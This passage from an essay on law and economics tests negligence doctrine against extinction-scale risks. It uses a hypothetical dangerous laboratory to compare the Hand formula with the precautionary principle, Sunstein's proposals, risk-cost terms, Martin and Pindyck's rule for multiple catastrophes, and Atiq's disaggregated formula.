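The precautionary principle addresses a different weakness, that a defendant can treat an unproven danger as no danger. Its versions vary in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without full proof of cause and effect. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* also quotes a version under which activities "should not proceed" if their possible harms are not fully understood.

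The Rio version is compatible with the Hand formula, because it covers only cost-effective measures. It would stop the laboratory from arguing that nobody has proved the danger, but someone would still have to compare $2 billion with $3 billion. The last version would close the laboratory until scientists fully understood the danger, whatever the research was worth.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. He develops the point in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that there are risks on all sides and that precautions create their own dangers.

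These dangers can be catastrophic too. Suppose the laboratory studies viruses, and each year its work has a three in 10 million chance of preventing a natural pandemic that would kill everyone. Running the laboratory and closing it both risk extinction. A strong precautionary principle forbids both, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either because their worst outcomes are the same. Under the strict reading of P in the Hand formula, however, closing the laboratory is clearly not a precaution, because it removes a one in 10 million chance of extinction but adds a three in 10 million chance.

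Sunstein has proposed two narrower principles. The first, from *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), is that regulators should take special precautions against the worst cases whenever a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and the probability of the catastrophe may be unknown.

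Only the last of these is a reason to replace the formula. The others are reasons to expect people to apply it badly, as Jaeger's mock jurors seemed to do when they gave little weight to the size of the loss. The main difficulty with the principle is that the word "special" doesn't specify how far the cost of a precaution may exceed the expected loss. If closing the laboratory cost $5 billion a year, the Hand formula would let it stay open, while Sunstein's principle might require closing it, depending on where that limit is set. In the virus example, the principle also supports special precautions against both dangers.

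The second principle, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), is that regulators who don't know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option," which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For example, a power company unsure how much damage a dam would do to a valley might pay to keep another site available. The principle fits extinction less well, because the option is worthless unless some warning comes before the disaster. If any experiment could cause extinction, regulators would have to buy the option before the first experiment, perhaps by paying for a year of further study.

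### Counting the spread of losses

The Hand formula uses only the average loss. Imagine a second laboratory that exposes each of the six billion people to an independent one in 10 million risk of death each year. It kills about 600 people every year, seldom fewer than 550 or more than 650. The first laboratory also kills 600 people a year on average, but in almost every year it kills nobody, and in one year out of 10 million it kills everybody. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 24 deaths for the second laboratory and 1.9 million for the first. Under the formula, both have an expected loss of $3 billion a year.

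Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, argues that this is a mistake. Precautions usually change the spread of possible losses as well as their average, and people who dislike risk will pay to reduce the spread. For example, they buy insurance although the premiums exceed the average payout. Economists often suggest adding a term for this risk cost to the formula, so that a precaution is required if:

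B < PL + R

Here R is the amount by which the precaution lowers the combined risk costs of injurers and victims. If the precaution raises them, R is negative.

For the first laboratory, R should not include each person's own dislike of danger. The figure of $5 million a life already reflects that dislike, because it comes from the pay people accept for taking small risks themselves. R would cover only how much worse it is for everyone to die at once. If that is worth $1 billion a year, closing the laboratory is justified at any cost up to $4 billion. But wage studies can't measure this amount, because the workers in them risk only their own lives, and a court with no evidence could choose an R large enough to justify any precaution.

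Markovits shows that the added term causes trouble even in ordinary cases, because risk costs depend on who pays for the accident. Suppose a precaution costs $110 and prevents $100 of expected loss. The victim dislikes risk and would pay another $20 to avoid it, while the company is indifferent to risk.

| | Standard formula | With R added |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | $110 > $100 | $110 < $120 |
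| Is the company negligent without the precaution? | No | Yes |
| Who pays for accidents? | The victim | The company |
| What the company does | Omits the precaution | Omits it, because paying $100 is cheaper |
| Total cost, including the victim's risk cost | $120 | $100 |

With R added, the company still omits the precaution, but the victim's $20 risk cost disappears because she now expects full compensation. This is the cheapest result, but oddly, the court reaches it by finding the company negligent for making the cheapest choice. Markovits thinks a court could not justify such a ruling as a matter of justice between the two parties, and identifies other cases in which no version of R leads the company to choose efficiently. The first problem would not arise with extinction, because nobody would be left to receive compensation and the victims would bear the risk however the court had ruled.

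### Acting only on wide margins

Posner knew that his figures for catastrophes were rough. Under what he called the "tolerable windows" approach, a government acts only where costs and benefits differ so clearly that small errors in the estimates cannot change the decision. It doesn't try to find the best level of precaution.

How far apart a precaution's cost and benefit must be is a matter of choice. Suppose one has to be at least ten times the other. The laboratory must then take any precaution that removes the danger for less than $300 million a year, and it may refuse any that costs more than $30 billion. Closing it costs $2 billion, which is between these limits, so the approach doesn't settle whether it should close. The approach works better for asteroids, where Posner found a 3,000-fold gap using inverse cost-benefit analysis, than for RHIC, where his figures are far too close together.

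Unlike a legislature, a court cannot leave a close question undecided. If the claimant must prove negligence, she loses when the court cannot tell whether the defendant was negligent. A rule that required a tenfold margin would therefore let the laboratory refuse a precaution worth nine times its cost without being found negligent.

Parson describes another of Posner's suggestions, a "modest version of the precautionary principle." Posner argued that people in rich countries gain little happiness from further wealth and spend much of it competing for status, so more wealth is unlikely to be worth an increase in catastrophic risk. This argument lowers B in the Hand formula. If half the value of the laboratory's research consisted of luxuries that would make nobody happier, closing it would cost $1 billion a year instead of $2 billion. Parson thinks Posner may be right about wealth, but objects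 that Posner never made the principle precise or said when he was using it. The argument is also weak when the benefits would go to poor people, to whom extra income still matters a great deal.

### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck's example of twelve catastrophes showed that a society can't pay for every precaution that seems worthwhile on its own. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, worked out how it should choose among them. A court can consider a café's guard rail separately because the rail hardly affects anyone's income, but a precaution that takes a third of everyone's income changes what every other precaution is worth to them.

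Their simplest example has two catastrophes, both certain to strike at the same future date. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would leave a quarter of it. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both today and at the future date. People's welfare from consumption C is –1/C, so each loss hurts more the poorer they already are.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
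|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | –5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.33 | –4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | –4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one of the two catastrophes, although they are identical and each seems worth preventing by itself. Preventing one costs 35% of society's consumption, and society would give up as much as 40% to do it while the other is still coming. Once society has prevented the first, people at the later date will be richer, so protecting them from the second is worth only 33% of what remains. The second 35% also comes out of a smaller income, so it hurts more.

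In their full model, catastrophes strike at random over an endless future. Martin and Pindyck measure each benefit and cost by its proportional effect on welfare, and find that benefits add up while costs multiply. Society should choose the set of precautions that makes this ratio largest:

(1 + the sum of the benefits) / (the product of 1 + each cost)

Suppose preventing the first of three catastrophes has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and preventing each of the other two has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing only the first gives a ratio of 1.33, preventing all three gives 1.37, and preventing only the second and third gives 1.41. The best plan therefore leaves out the catastrophe that society would prevent if it could prevent only one. Choosing precautions in order of value, starting with the most valuable, can lead to the wrong set of precautions.

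The correction is negligible for a single laboratory, because closing it costs only 0.002% of world consumption if the world consumes $100 trillion a year. But suppose there were 100,000 such laboratories, each with its own danger worth $3 billion a year to remove. Under the Hand formula, society should close them all, but under Martin and Pindyck's rule, with the same aversion to loss as in the table, it should close only about 17,000.

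The result depends on how much more a given loss hurts people as they become poorer. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, a milder assumption, each precaution can be judged separately. The same is true if precautions and catastrophes both affect the rate of economic growth instead of the level of consumption, though Martin and Pindyck find that way of modeling costs less reasonable.

Courts could hardly use this rule. A judge would need a list of every major danger and the cost of preventing each one, and even 20 dangers can be combined in more than a million ways. The judge would also have to tell a claimant that the defendant was free to endanger her because society had better uses for its money. Legislatures already have to make such choices when they divide a budget.

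### Comparing people one at a time

The expected loss of $3 billion is the sum of six billion losses of 50 cents each. Some legal philosophers doubt that negligence law should add up people's losses and gains in this way.

Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, defends the formula as a guide to what matters but rejects its economic reading. He argues that negligence law treats a person's physical safety as especially urgent, so he denies that every harm can be offset by a large enough benefit. He has support from Hand, who wrote in *Conway v. O'Brien* that deciding how much care to require involves a "choice between incommensurables."

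Keating does not turn this priority into a formula, but he notes that federal rules on some grave risks set "feasible" or "safety based" standards. Broadly, a feasibility standard requires every safeguard that an industry can afford while still operating, and a safety-based standard requires reducing the danger to a level that counts as safe. If a safeguard costing $1 billion a year removed a tenth of the laboratory's danger, it would prevent only $300 million of expected loss. The Hand formula would not require it, but a feasibility standard would if the laboratory could afford it. A safety-based standard might require nothing, because each person's risk of death is one in 10 million a year and regulators often accept ten times that for an individual. Giving priority to each person's safety may therefore do little about a danger that is tiny for each person, even if it is enormous for everyone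 together.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq 2026) proposes a more exact rule. A court first compares the largest burden the precaution would place on any one person with the largest expected loss any one person would face without it. If one amount exceeds the other by more than a set margin, E, the person with more at stake wins. Otherwise, the court treats the two as tied and compares the next pair. If every pair is tied, the court adds up all the burdens and expected losses and applies the ordinary formula.

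Two of Atiq's examples show how this differs from adding up:

- A company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of $10,000 in damage to the only resident of a town. The ordinary formula excuses the company because the expected loss is $1,000. But the cost works out at $10.01 for each of its 100 shareholders, far less than the resident's $1,000, so under Atiq's rule the company is negligent.
- Kima sells envelopes that give each of 1,000,001 buyers a 1% risk of a $1 paper cut. A safer design would cost her $10,000. The total expected loss is one cent more than that, so she is negligent under the ordinary formula. Under Atiq's rule she is not, because no buyer has more than a cent at stake.

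Atiq thinks this explains the verdict against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Ford had told regulators that a safer design would cost $11 a car, or $137 million across the industry, and would prevent only $49.5 million of harm. Atiq raises the value of a life from the official $200,000 to $1 million, to reflect the victims with the most to lose, and gets an expected loss of $17.50 for each buyer, which is more than $11. But that higher value alone would have led the ordinary formula to require the safer design, since it raises the total harm to about $192 million. Atiq's more convincing point is that some buyers faced far more than the average risk, while the cost to each shareholder would have been negligible.

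In the laboratory example, everyone has the same 50 cents at stake, and the verdict depends on who bears the $2 billion cost of closing the laboratory. The ordinary formula requires closing it no matter who bears that cost.

| Who bears the cost | Cost to each | Atiq's rule with E at $1,000 | Atiq's rule with E at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $2 billion | Stay open | Stay open |
| 1 million shareholders | $2,000 | Stay open | Tie, so close |
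| Everyone on Earth | 33 cents | Tie, so close | Tie, so close |

When a danger threatens everyone equally, a laboratory that is negligent when people are compared one at a time is also negligent under the ordinary formula. If nobody's burden is more than 50 cents, the total burden for six billion people can't be more than $3 billion, so the formula would require the precaution too. But a laboratory can be negligent under the formula without being negligent when people are compared one at a time.

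The choice of E is also a problem. At Atiq's illustrative value of $10,000, the resident and the shareholders would be tied, as would Kima and her buyers. The ordinary formula would then decide both cases and give the results Atiq wanted to avoid.

A deeper objection is that the rule discounts each person's loss by its probability before comparing it with other people's losses. If the laboratory were certain to kill 600 particular people every year, their claims would easily outweigh those of shareholders who stood to lose $2,000. But when the same expected number of deaths comes from a tiny risk to everyone, the largest claim against the laboratory falls to 50 cents. Comparing the full loss of a life with $2,000 would avoid this problem, but it would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of killing someone.

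As a partial remedy, Atiq suggests letting E grow with the gap between the total burden and the total expected loss. A court could then ask a larger sacrifice of the laboratory's owners when the world as a whole stood to gain more from closing it. With a gap of $1 billion a year, the shareholders' $2,000 might count as a tie, depending on how fast E grows, which Atiq does not specify.
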